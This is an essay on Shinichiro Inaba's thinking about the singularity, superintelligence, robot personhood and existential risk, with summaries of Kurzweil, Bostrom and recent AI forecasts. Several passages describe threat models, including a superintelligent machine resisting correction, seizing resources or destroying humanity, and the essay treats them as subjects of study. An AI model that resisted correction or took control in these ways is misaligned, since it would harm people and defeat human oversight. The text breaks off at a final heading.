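# Shinichiro Inaba on the singularity and superintelligence

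## The singularity debate in Japan and Inaba's part in it

Shinichiro Inaba is a Japanese social philosopher who writes on space ethics, robots, labour and science fiction. He is a professor in the Faculty of Sociology at Meiji Gakuin University, according to the entry *稲葉 振一郎* in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants. His work on intelligent machines and the far future of humanity began to appear in the 2010s, when two claims from abroad were gaining an audience in Japan. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a technological singularity, a point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast to foresee, would arrive in about 2045. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, warned of superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

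Inaba does not fully accept or dismiss either claim. He knows of nothing that would in principle stop a machine from matching a human being, but he thinks it futile to calculate the exact path of the future and doubts that a society would have much reason to make such machines in large numbers. He takes Bostrom's worry about human extinction seriously but disagrees with his remedy, a single world authority that Bostrom calls a singleton. He considers rule by superior machines a real problem and approaches it through Isaac Asimov's robot novels.

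### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, as one case of a wider "law of accelerating returns", under which technology and even the evolution of the universe advance exponentially. Takuya Matsuda (2014), in *2045年問題* ("The Year 2045 Problem"), reports that Kurzweil uses this law to predict that a machine will pass the Turing test around 2029 and that the singularity will follow around 2045. A machine passes the test if a judge who talks with it and with a person, both out of sight, cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil also expects artificial intelligence to be conscious by about 2029.

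The later date rests on an estimate in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015) quotes for Japanese readers in *編集にあたって* ("On Editing This Issue"). Kurzweil expects that by the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world will spend about 10¹² dollars a year on such computing. That would add a billion machines and 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity every year, which he equates with a billion times all human intelligence today. This implies that he puts the intelligence of all living humans at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of one of those 1,000-dollar computers.

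The multiplication is correct if the trend holds. But the conclusion also depends on a link between calculations per second and intelligence, which chip prices cannot establish.

### The intelligence explosion

An older argument does without dates. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, and its steps are these:

1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of human beings.
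2. Suppose that people build a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. It then surpasses them at designing machines too.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the second can be more intelligent than the first.
4. The same reasoning holds for the second machine and for each one after it.
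5. If every machine does what it is capable of doing, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good inferred that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. The "if" in the fifth step matters because a machine that can design its successor also needs the opportunity and the means to do so. The steps also don't specify the size of each gain, and a series of gains can continue forever without the total exceeding a fixed limit.

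In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a second version of the argument, based on speed. Suppose processors double in speed every two years, and machines as able as human engineers take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + … add up to four years. Within that time processor speed would pass every finite limit, unless it reached a physical limit first.

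### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks what would happen to everyone else if one machine went through such a process. He is more cautious than Kurzweil about timing. According to Miles Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom takes expert opinion to give human-level machines a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, with much earlier and much later dates also possible. He examines other routes to superintelligence, including computer emulations of human brains and genetic enhancement, but considers AI the most plausible.

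Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. At first the effort comes from human developers. Past a "crossover point" most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in ability increases the effort behind the next. Bostrom does not rule out a slow rise, but he thinks a fast or moderate one is likely enough to prepare for. A single project might then get so far ahead of its rivals that it could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were.

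Two further theses explain why those goals might be bad for people. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence is only a measure of how well an agent attains its goals. A mind as powerful as Einstein's could have the final goal of counting the blades of grass in a yard. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means: their own survival, the preservation of their present goals, better cognition and technology, and more resources. A machine with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore have reasons to resist correction and to take what people need. Even a kind-sounding goal can go wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined a machine that is ordered to keep people safe and happy and seals them in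 concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Brundage was persuaded that the risk should be taken seriously but considered the case for a sudden takeover unsettled. He cites three doubters. The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so no project could leave the world behind by improving it in one place. Katja Grace, a researcher who examined the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between the money spent on a technology and its later rate of progress, which makes the fraction a less reliable guide. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspects that growing complexity may block progress for machines and humans alike, and points out that whales and elephants have larger brains than people without being superintelligent. These objections concern the speed and extent of the rise in machine intelligence. They don't refute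 the orthogonality thesis, so it remains possible that a capable machine might pursue something nobody wanted.

### The debate reaches Japan

Matsuda, a physicist, did much to publicise Kurzweil's date in Japan. He published a book on the "year 2045 problem" in 2013 and presented a paper of the same name at the 2014 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He is interested in the singularity partly because he expects industrial civilisation to run short of resources within decades and regards a sustainable society as unrealistic. By the end of the century, he argues, humanity will have died out, fallen back into a stone age, or turned into something beyond the human, and the singularity would mark the start of that last change. He also argued that Japan might need a strong AI of its own with a Japanese spirit, because a conscious machine would learn its values from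 whoever raised it, as a child does.

The Information Processing Society of Japan covered the subject in the January 2015 issue of its magazine, with the question of whether only thirty years remain until the singularity as the title. Tsukamoto, who introduced the issue, wrote that the idea was fairly popular in Europe and America and attracted large sums of money there. In Japan, he wrote, few people knew of it, hardly anyone funded research on it, and the government's long-term science strategy omitted it. He wanted a much larger discussion and had invited philosophers and science fiction writers as well as computer scientists.

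The contributors did not all mean the same thing by "singularity." Tsukamoto used it for the bend in the curve of scientific progress once machines do the science. Matsuda's article for the issue, *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* (2014) ("Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence"), defines it as the point at which artificial intelligence exceeds the abilities of all humans combined, and uses "superintelligence" only for machines that do so. That is a higher bar than Bostrom's, which compares the machine with human performance in each domain rather than with all humans combined.

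One contributor, Yukio-Pegio Gunji (2015), rejects the idea of the singularity outright. In *シンギュラリティ* ("Singularity"), he contrasts "vertical" calculation, which repeats an operation under a single scale of value, with "horizontal" calculation, which moves among meanings, sensations and feelings that have no common scale. He argues that people can lose to machines only where there is a common scale. There is none, for example, when two people eat the same grilled fish, so neither can be said to taste it better.

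Gunji supports this by describing how a brain interprets what it senses. In ordinary Bayesian inference, which revises hypotheses in light of data, the brain is like a climber who judges the way up by the slope underfoot. This works when there is one peak, but successive stimuli produce several, and the climber may get stuck on a low one. To escape, the brain has to bring in a different interpretation, and no rule determines which one. Gunji concludes that a program could model a person's judgement but never replace it, and that the hope of living on as software is an illusion. He grants that intelligent robots may enter society and interfere with human lives, though he thinks living things have always had to put up with intruders. His argument counts against Kurzweil's hope that people will upload their minds into computers, but less against Bostrom, whose machine could achieve its goals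 without sharing human tastes.

The economist Tomohiro Inoue of Komazawa University turned the debate to work and income. His slides *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the Society of 2050") summarize his 2016 book on artificial intelligence and the economy, in which he predicts general AI around 2030, explosive growth and serious unemployment, and sees a need for a universal, unconditional basic income. In the slides' growth model, once machines need no human workers, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A the level of technology. If the economy invests a share s of its output, machines wear out at rate δ and technology improves at rate g, then output grows at the rate sA₀eᵍᵗ − δ + g, where A₀ is the starting level of technology. The first term grows exponentially, so growth keeps accelerating. This result assumes that production needs no labour at all, and the equation describes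 only what the economy can produce. Inoue fears that demand may not keep up and that a deflationary slump could follow.

Akira Kurahone's Japanese translation of Bostrom's book came out in 2017. Inaba cites it in his 2022 research note *巨大事故，グローバル災害と人類の未来* ("Giant Accidents, Global Disasters and the Future of Humanity"). The note is mainly about Bostrom's broader idea of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

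### Inaba's writings

The title of the Japanese edition of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* means "The Birth of the Posthuman". Inaba also uses the word "posthuman", but he takes it from science fiction. A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humanity, whether biological, mechanical or software, that differs greatly from present humans. In *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, Inaba (2023) shows the range with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, set in a future solar system where some people have modified living bodies, some have robot bodies, and "citizens" exist only as conscious programs. He sees a change in the idea of life behind such stories. If living things and robots both process information, an organism is a robot that arose naturally, and a mind is software that might run on either.

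His main texts on these matters fall into the following order:

- 2013: Inaba spoke to a bioethics study group in Kyoto on 21 September and 28 December. The talks became Inaba's *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* ("Where Space Ethics, Robot Ethics and Human Enhancement Ethics Meet"), which deals with forecasting, space settlement and robots that people could not help treating as persons. It names neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom, so its bearing on them is an inference.
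- 2015: On 15 May he lectured at Kochi University of Technology on robots and space. His slides, *宇宙倫理学の試み* (2015) ("An Attempt at Space Ethics"), refer the audience back to the Kyoto article.
- 2016: He published an introduction to space ethics with the subtitle "Do Artificial Intelligences Dream of Space Colonies?" Its guiding question, which Hirotsugu Ohba (2018), in *稲葉振一郎著『宇宙倫理学入門』*, picks out in a review, is what kinds of space development and settlement a liberal ethics could permit.
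- 2019: A second book followed, on robots and the future of humanity, under the title "Do We Need a Galactic Empire?"
- 2021: Inaba's research note *世代間倫理の論じ方* ("How to Discuss Intergenerational Ethics") looks back on both books and takes up what the survival of humanity would mean.
- 2022: The research note on global disasters, which grew out of a trial lecture for high-school students, discusses Bostrom by name and at length.
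- 2023: The article on Asimov came out in English in January. It mentions the technological singularity and superintelligence together and cites Bostrom.

Masahiro Morioka (2023), who edited the special issue containing the Asimov article, explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* that the contributors had finished their papers by spring 2020, but the pandemic and other problems delayed publication. Inaba therefore wrote on Asimov's robots more than two years before he drafted the note on Bostrom in September 2022, though this order is not clear from the last two dates.

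## Whether human-level machines can be forecast, and who would build them

Kurzweil's predicted dates depend on extending a trend decades into the future. Inaba doubts that anyone can do this for a whole society, and he opens the Kyoto article, first presented in 2013, by asking why the future is so hard for science to study. Applying his doubt to Kurzweil is an inference, and it is unclear whether Inaba names Kurzweil in his 2016 and 2019 books or his online writing.

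### Paths and possibilities

Scientists often study a changing system by writing equations for how its quantities affect one another over time. Solving the equations from today's values gives the path the system will take. Most such equations have no exact solution, but Inaba's main objection is that living things and societies develop in ways that bring in variables the equations did not contain. Some of these are new, while others existed all along but were too small to matter.

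A modeller could try to allow for this with a hidden variable that controls how many other variables there are. Inaba calls this rigging the game, because the modeller would have to know in advance what nobody yet knows, so the method works only in retrospect.

A fast-growing factor can be too small to notice for a long time. Suppose one factor starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another starts at 0.01 and doubles every year. After ten years the first is about 259 and the second about 10, so a model that leaves out the second still captures 96 per cent of the total. Six years later the first is about 460 and the second about 655, and the same model misses more than half of the total.

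Inaba concludes that researchers should give up trying to calculate the path the future will take, but can still roughly map the possible paths by working out which factors may become important. His discussion of space colonies contains an example, though he does not present it as one. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill designed colonies on the assumption that humanity would soon outgrow the Earth, but population growth then slowed sharply. O'Neill also probably did not foresee today's dense communication networks, which give people a reason to stay close enough to Earth to talk without long delays.

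Most people want to know which future will actually happen, and mapping the possibilities does not show which one will. Inaba sees a use for science fiction here. A writer can take one interesting possibility and describe it vividly enough to appeal to everyday experience, a method that Brian David Johnson, writing about product development, calls "science fiction prototyping". Inaba considers it fruitless to read such a story as a straightforward forecast, but a good one also gives readers a sense of the surrounding possibilities, which science is better equipped to examine.

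But Inaba also makes forecasts. He expects market economies, the rule of law and liberal ideas to last, even if humanity spreads into space and robotics advances dramatically. These broad forecasts are safer than predicting a date, but a new factor could overturn them too. Ohba presses this point in his review of Inaba's introduction to space ethics. In that book, Inaba states his liberalism in the first chapter, discusses person-like robots in the fifth and reconsiders liberalism in the last. Ohba suggests that by the time of interstellar travel, AI that surpasses humans may play the leading part. He adds that if human ethics is a product of evolution, a new environment may also produce a different ethics, and liberalism may not last. In effect, Ohba applies Inaba's objection to forecasting to Inaba's own liberalism, though he does not put it that way.

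### The forecaster's reply

Kurzweil's forecast combines several growth curves. In a 2012 introduction for Japanese readers, Matsuda explains that Kurzweil extends Moore's law to biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he means artificial intelligence. Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the body to connect human brains to outside computers, so his forecast depends on the curves continuing and also interacting in a particular way. Inaba thinks nobody can calculate such interactions in advance.

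Kurzweil's reply, in *The Singularity Is Near*, is that computing kept growing along the same overall trend through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, though each was a new factor when it arrived. A total can be easier to predict than its parts. This is a good defence of a forecast about the price of computing, but not of the further step to intelligence. The two men disagree only about the decades before the singularity, since what follows it is unforeseeable by definition.

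Forecasters now work over much shorter periods and publish their errors. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, described a rapid rise of AI in its scenario *AI 2027* and has since compared it with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a later note raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. In the spring the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI reaches that level when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

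The group has also changed what it measures. Its original model relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. In August they added two measures: companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

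A much larger revision followed in November. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Tune"), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It also judged that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, though the public report omits the specific evidence.

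Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from these estimates that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the cases that match the new speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, though the median is later if the cases must also match the smaller speed-up estimated for May.

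Inaba could point out that the forecasters missed an important change only three months ahead. The forecasters could answer that they had long predicted the change. Their model already included AI's contribution to AI research but gave it too low a value. Lifland and colleagues consider wrong parameters and structural faults in the model as explanations but reach no firm conclusion. If the parameters were wrong, better measurement may be enough, but a structural fault would be closer to the problem Inaba describes. The forecast also leaves out the pause or substantial slowdown that the forecasters call for, though a successful pause would change the path.

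A set of dated probabilities is closer to Inaba's map of possibilities than to a single path. It can also help a government decide which future to prepare for first, which a list of possible futures can't do. His objection is strong against a date thirty years away, but much weaker against a one-year forecast that its makers check and revise every few months.

### Reasons to make a person

In the Kochi lecture, Inaba separates four questions about robots with human-level autonomy: whether they are possible in principle, whether engineers could build them, whether they would be worth building, and whether anyone should build them. On the first, he says only that nobody has shown them to be impossible. Without trying to define a mind, he argues in the Kyoto article that a machine counts as roughly as intelligent and free as a human being if people cannot help treating it as a person.

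Inaba asks why anyone would want to manufacture persons when the world already has natural persons, his term for biological humans. A robot is useful when it does what a human body cannot, and then it should have the shape that the work requires. For work that suits a human body, a human is usually the most efficient choice. Inaba also argues that a robot could acquire human-level judgement only by living among others in a society, which would require a body that people find easy to be with. A digging machine with a human mind would be a "monster", shut out from the company that such a mind needs.

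Inaba finds a way around this problem in *PLUTO*, Naoki Urasawa's manga based on a story by Osamu Tezuka, in which combat robots have a second, human-looking body for daily life. But this brings back the question of why the robots need minds at all when people could operate machines by remote control. He answers that some work may be too fast for human nerves or too far away for remote control, yet still require judgement on the spot.

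Demand is a further difficulty. Inaba accepts that research on person-like robots could yield enough knowledge to justify the effort, and he expects developers to look after a few prototypes much as parents look after children. Mass production is harder to justify. A customer who buys a person and keeps it as property owns a slave, while a manufacturer who frees each robot on completion avoids this wrong but has no obvious way to recover the cost. People who want a child can have one, and he thinks those who cannot have a genetically related child would adopt before they bought a robot.

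This argument deals with households and firms in a liberal market. Ohba objects that nationalism has driven space development more than liberalism has, and the same could be true of robots, since a state might pay for machines that no customer wanted.

### The interstellar case

Inaba finds one strong use for person-like robots, in travel to other stars. A ship moving at 5 per cent of the speed of light would need 200 years to reach a star ten light years away. Unless people lived far longer or could safely hibernate, the crew would have to raise several generations on board, with no prospect of rescue. A small robot probe would need no life support and no fuel for a return journey. But a message home from that star would take ten years, and the reply another ten. A probe that met intelligent beings could not wait for instructions, so it would need something close to human judgement.

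Even this need is narrow, since Inaba thinks there is very likely no civilisation using radio within a few dozen light years, and ordinary probes can study stars and planets. In the Kochi lecture he adds that a visit would make sense only after observers on Earth had found a promising candidate.

A moral problem remains even where the need is real. A robot designed for a one-way mission and forced to go on it would be a person made for someone else's purpose. Human beings can volunteer for such a mission because they had other lives open to them, but a robot built for it has had no such choice. Inaba notes the paradox that people would then owe the robot more care than they owe a human volunteer, because the robot depends on its makers much as a child does. A low cost would not be enough to justify sending the robot, because it has rights. It would have to give informed consent and receive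 some reward.

Consent to a space mission might be easier to obtain from robots than from modified humans. Inaba supposes that a robot's mind might move between bodies, or run on a network and operate a body from a distance, so it would not have to give up its ordinary life for the mission. Willing candidates would also be more common in a society that already contained many kinds of person. But he rejects creating such a society to explore space, because that would be incompatible with liberal principles.

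### Custody, then freedom

His remedy is to treat the manufactured person as a child. Parents may hope that a child will take over the family business or support them in old age, and may encourage this, but they may not force it. Inaba would therefore let a maker or buyer hold a robot for a limited time, provided it later becomes free. He compares the arrangement to indentured service and to the position of a freed slave. Once the owner has recovered the investment, a robot that wants freedom and is capable of it should receive it. If both wish to continue, they can agree on an employment contract.

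The arrangement addresses the manufacturer's concern about costs, but the comparison with children is inexact because Inaba's robot, unlike a child, must pay back the cost of its upbringing before it may leave home. An owner who kept the accounts could prolong the debt. Inaba does not expect good will to be enough to keep the system stable. Robots would have to claim their rights, and even then he predicts abuses far worse than those that human servants and children have suffered.

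A maker might also design a robot to want the work. Inaba answers that built-in restrictions can never be absolute, because a robot that learns from experience forms itself as a person does and may find ways round them. This explains why the robot might come to refuse, but it doesn't show that an early "yes" from a robot designed to agree is free consent.

### Sheepdogs and AI agents

Inaba expects society to avoid most of these difficulties by keeping robots at the level of working animals. Such a robot would be like a sheepdog, which acts with some independence but cannot represent its owner or bear legal responsibility. He thinks these robots may pose a harder ethical problem than robots that are full persons, to whom people could simply extend existing rights. Because the language of rights and duties would not fit the animal-like robots, he looks to ideas of care and training.

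A discussion paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications makes a similar argument and cites both Inaba and Bostrom. It suggests that a machine that learns by pursuing its own goals may need some consideration even when it is only a tool, much as animals do. According to the paper, a human-level machine would need rights, because a society that discriminated against such machines might be unable to stop discrimination among humans. The machine would also have to be acceptable to people, so it should not be frightening or far better than they are at everything. The paper then raises the question of who would want a machine that needed both these limits and full rights.

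Inaba wrote the texts discussed here before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they do not discuss the chatbots and agents that followed. The AI agents of 2026 only partly fit the comparison with sheepdogs. They are still legally tools for which people and companies are responsible, but they can do far more than any working animal. They write software, and the companies that build them use them for part of the research on their successors, a use that the Kyoto article does not consider.

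Yet Inaba writes that an autonomous machine is valuable because its owner can hand over a complicated job that needs judgement, and that a machine with that much judgement can also go against its owner. The machine's value gives companies a reason to exceed the limit he expected them to observe. Inaba treats judgement, will and a place in society as going together, but current systems acquired much of their skill from written text, without growing up among people. A company can therefore build a machine with judgement without settling whether the machine is also a person with rights.

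### What natural persons could still trade

The Kyoto article ends with the economics of a society in which manufactured persons are common. Inaba starts from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, where people who live on as software run at less than a tenth of human speed and depend on investments made before they died. He argues that if they ran as fast as people with bodies, they could earn a living by processing information or operating robots in dangerous places. They would still need others to maintain the computers they run on, so both sides would gain from trade.

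But manufactured persons might go on to exceed natural persons in both number and ability. Inaba observes that natural persons would keep a comparative advantage even if they were worse at everything. He asks what that advantage would be but doesn't answer.

Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up. The figures below are only an illustration.

| One hour of work | Research | or care | Research given up per unit of care |
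|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Machine | 100 units | 10 units | 10 units |

The machine is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten units of research for each unit of care it provides, while the human gives up only one. Both gain if the human specialises in care and trades each unit for between one and ten units of research. At a rate of five, an hour of care brings the human five units of research instead of the one that the human could produce alone, and the machine gives up five units instead of ten. The rate cannot exceed ten, because the machine would then provide the care itself. So an hour of human care earns at most ten units of research, a tenth of what the machine produces in an hour.

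That may still be a good income if machine time is scarce. But if makers can freely add machines, competition pushes the price of a machine hour down towards its running cost. If that cost is one dollar, an hour of human work earns at most ten cents, which may not buy food. People can therefore gain from trade, as the theory predicts, and still not earn a living wage.

Even the gain from trade depends on machines having a larger advantage over people in some tasks than in others. If a machine hour yielded 100 units of either research or care, both sides would give up one unit of research for each unit of care, and they would have no reason to trade. Inoue (2025) gives a reason to expect the advantage to become more even. He points out that AI becomes more like a person as it improves, unlike the steam engine, which economists often compare with AI and which caused only local and temporary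 unemployment.

People might still pay more for care or company because it comes from another natural person. Inaba does not discuss this, and one of his examples makes it less certain. He says software persons could sell entertainment in virtual theme parks, where they would play the characters that human visitors come to meet.

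## Bostrom's single world authority or scattered settlements in space

Inaba doubts that a market would produce person-like robots in large numbers, but a single badly designed machine could be enough to cause a catastrophe. His 2022 research note on giant accidents covers the wider class of dangers in which Bostrom includes such a machine. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

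The note mentions the dangers of AI only in an endnote. Most of its argument is about nuclear war, natural disasters and accidents in large technical systems, so applying it to superintelligence is partly an inference.

### Learning without a second chance

People learned to manage floods, epidemics and industrial accidents through repeated experience. Bostrom argues that this method fails for existential risks, because nobody could use the lesson afterwards. Societies would have to foresee each threat and pay to prevent it before it had ever occurred. He allows that some experience is partly useful, since small asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the danger from large ones. Inaba accepts the argument and agrees that prevention has to come first.

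He discusses the same difficulty in an article on the "contact paradox", which he also drafted in 2022. Keith Cooper, who writes on the search for extraterrestrial life, gave this name to the problem that people would need experience of contact with other civilisations before they could signal to them safely. Inaba thinks superintelligence presents a similar problem. He does not consider either case hopeless, because aliens and machines must obey the same physics and mathematics as people, so theory can partly replace experience. But a theory of conflict also requires facts about the parties, which are missing.

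In an appendix, Inaba calculates how much effort it would be worth putting into contact. Suppose that effort r succeeds with probability r/(1 + r) and that success brings a benefit b. The expected benefit minus the effort is br/(1 + r) − r, which is greatest when r = √b − 1. Since b is uncertain, a planner has to choose a single value for it. In Inaba's example, the average benefit is about 1.65, the median is 1 and the most likely value is about 0.37. A planner who uses the average should make an effort of about 0.28, but one who uses the median or the most likely value should make none.

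This example assumes that contact cannot do any harm. If every outcome were worse by 0.65 or more, doing nothing would be the better choice even judged by the average. Inaba does not apply the model to superintelligence, where the main dispute is over how large the loss could be.

### Accidents and rehearsals

The sociologist Charles Perrow gives a reason to doubt that prevention can always succeed. His theory of "normal accidents" concerns large, complex systems that are tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects the others. Some parts interact in ways the designers did not intend and the operators have not noticed, so a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. One of Perrow's examples is the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A university is complex too, but its parts are loosely connected, so trouble in one department does not immediately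 bring down the rest.

Perrow considers serious accidents in tightly coupled systems inevitable in the long run. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal accident each year, for example, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. But this assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total risk could never exceed 20 per cent.

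Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as the crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Karl Weick, a social psychologist, stresses the role of imagination in these organisations. As Inaba interprets him, their members treat a minor fault as a hint of a larger accident and work through that accident in their minds. They gain some of the benefit of trial and error without the damage, which could help even with disasters that have never happened.

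Inaba warns against assuming that the whole world could become an organisation of this kind. He also describes Weick's idea of "sensemaking", which means deciding what kind of situation one is in before choosing what to do. People often manage this only after they have come through the situation. Inaba does not say so, but this is a serious weakness if people may not survive the first failure.

Perrow's theory suggests building fewer such systems and preparing for the aftermath of accidents. Inaba suspects that this advice assumes that disasters will be no larger than one country and that people outside can help. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) also look beyond the initial hazard, suggesting that a civilisation's vulnerabilities and exposure may contribute most to existential risk.

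### Insurance when everyone is hit

Insurance combines saving over time with sharing losses among people alive at the same time. A house fire is rare for any one household but happens regularly in a large group, so everyone's premiums can cover the few households that have one. In a global catastrophe everyone suffers the loss together, so people can't share it and can only prepare by saving over generations.

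Scientists can estimate how often huge eruptions and asteroid impacts occur, so insurers would not necessarily lack probabilities. Inaba's objection to insurance is that after a disaster that killed hundreds of millions or billions of people, too few insurers might survive to pay the claims. Money might also have stopped working, and a payment is useless if there is nothing to buy. He therefore recommends storing goods that survivors can use directly, much as countries store food and fuel in case a war cuts off trade.

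Inaba uses simple figures to explain why even ordinary insurers have trouble with rare, enormous losses. The yearly premium has to equal the loss divided by the average number of years between disasters.

| Average interval | Loss, if proportional to the interval | Yearly premium | Loss, if it grows with the square | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
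| 100 years | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If losses grow with the square of the interval, the rarest disasters cost the most to insure. The premiums also cover the loss only on average. A fund that collects 1,000 a year has 10,000 after ten years, and if the worst disaster came then, the fund could pay only 1 per cent of the cost. Grain stores have the same timing problem, and they are useless against a disaster that leaves no survivors.

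### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful friendly superintelligence could be a singleton. Even a shared moral code might qualify if people enforced it well enough to act together.

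Any of these singletons could solve global coordination problems. Two states may both want to avoid an arms race, yet each keeps building weapons because it cannot trust the other to stop. A singleton could enforce an agreement between them. It could also prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors use up the resources they are competing for.

Bostrom also sees a danger in competition among minds that run on computers. These minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people do. Those that spent some of their resources on unproductive pleasures, whom he calls "hobbyists", would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing the others, but rival societies without the tax would then outcompete it. Only an agency with authority over every society could protect hobbyists everywhere.

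He does not assume that a singleton would be good. If a state fails, its people may emigrate, or its neighbours may intervene or provide a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and surveillance might make it permanent. In 2002, Bostrom had already listed a repressive world government among the possible existential disasters.

Citing Bostrom's 2002 paper, Inaba writes that Bostrom considers a strong, centralised singleton necessary for dealing with existential risks. The paper makes a narrower claim. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" only in the appendix, where he says that one may be the only way to avoid the evolutionary decline of the hobbyists. For other dangers he wants an international framework and a security system that can prevent arms races, and he leaves open which policies would bring this about. Inaba is more accurate about democracy, explaining that Bostrom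 may seem to recommend dictatorship but thinks a singleton could meet the requirements of liberal democracy.

Inaba objects that Weick's organisations need people who are free to imagine what might go wrong, and that it is unclear whether a highly centralised world authority would leave them that freedom. But Bostrom expressly denies that a singleton must be rigid or unimaginative. It might even keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution. The two ideas are therefore compatible in principle, but this does not show how to build such a singleton or keep it open once it has no rivals.

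### What would have to survive

In his 2021 article on obligations between generations, Inaba explains why he left extinction out of his 2016 book on space ethics. He thought it would confuse the book's argument about liberal ethics, and he feared that the aim of preventing extinction could justify almost anything. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom defends a pre-emptive attack on a country that refuses to control a technology capable of destroying everyone, if persuasion has failed. This supports Inaba's fear, though Inaba does not refer to the passage.

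Inaba then asks what counts as the survival of humanity. He reads Bostrom's existential risk as, strictly speaking, the risk of never reaching a posthuman civilisation, and takes the underlying aim to be individual immortality. This is only partly right. Bostrom does count permanent stagnation as a disaster even if people live on, but he also counts futures in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then loses nearly everything of value. On immortality, he discusses the view that people now alive should live to become posthuman, but leaves the question unresolved.

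For his own answer, Inaba adapts an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in a person's life is a series of overlapping psychological links, such as memories, not a fixed identity. Inaba proposes similar links between generations, with each generation passing on its knowledge and caring for the next. In his view, humanity is the whole chain of these links, a project that people have to keep going. Its later members could include machines or beings very unlike present humans.

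Such a definition may count too many outcomes as survival. In the "contact paradox" article, Inaba asks what a superintelligence that destroyed biological humanity would be, if not an heir to human culture and knowledge. But a machine whose only goal was to count blades of grass could know everything people have written and value none of it. The 2021 article refers to heirs to human values as well as knowledge, and the machine would not qualify by that standard.

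### Settlements that share only knowledge

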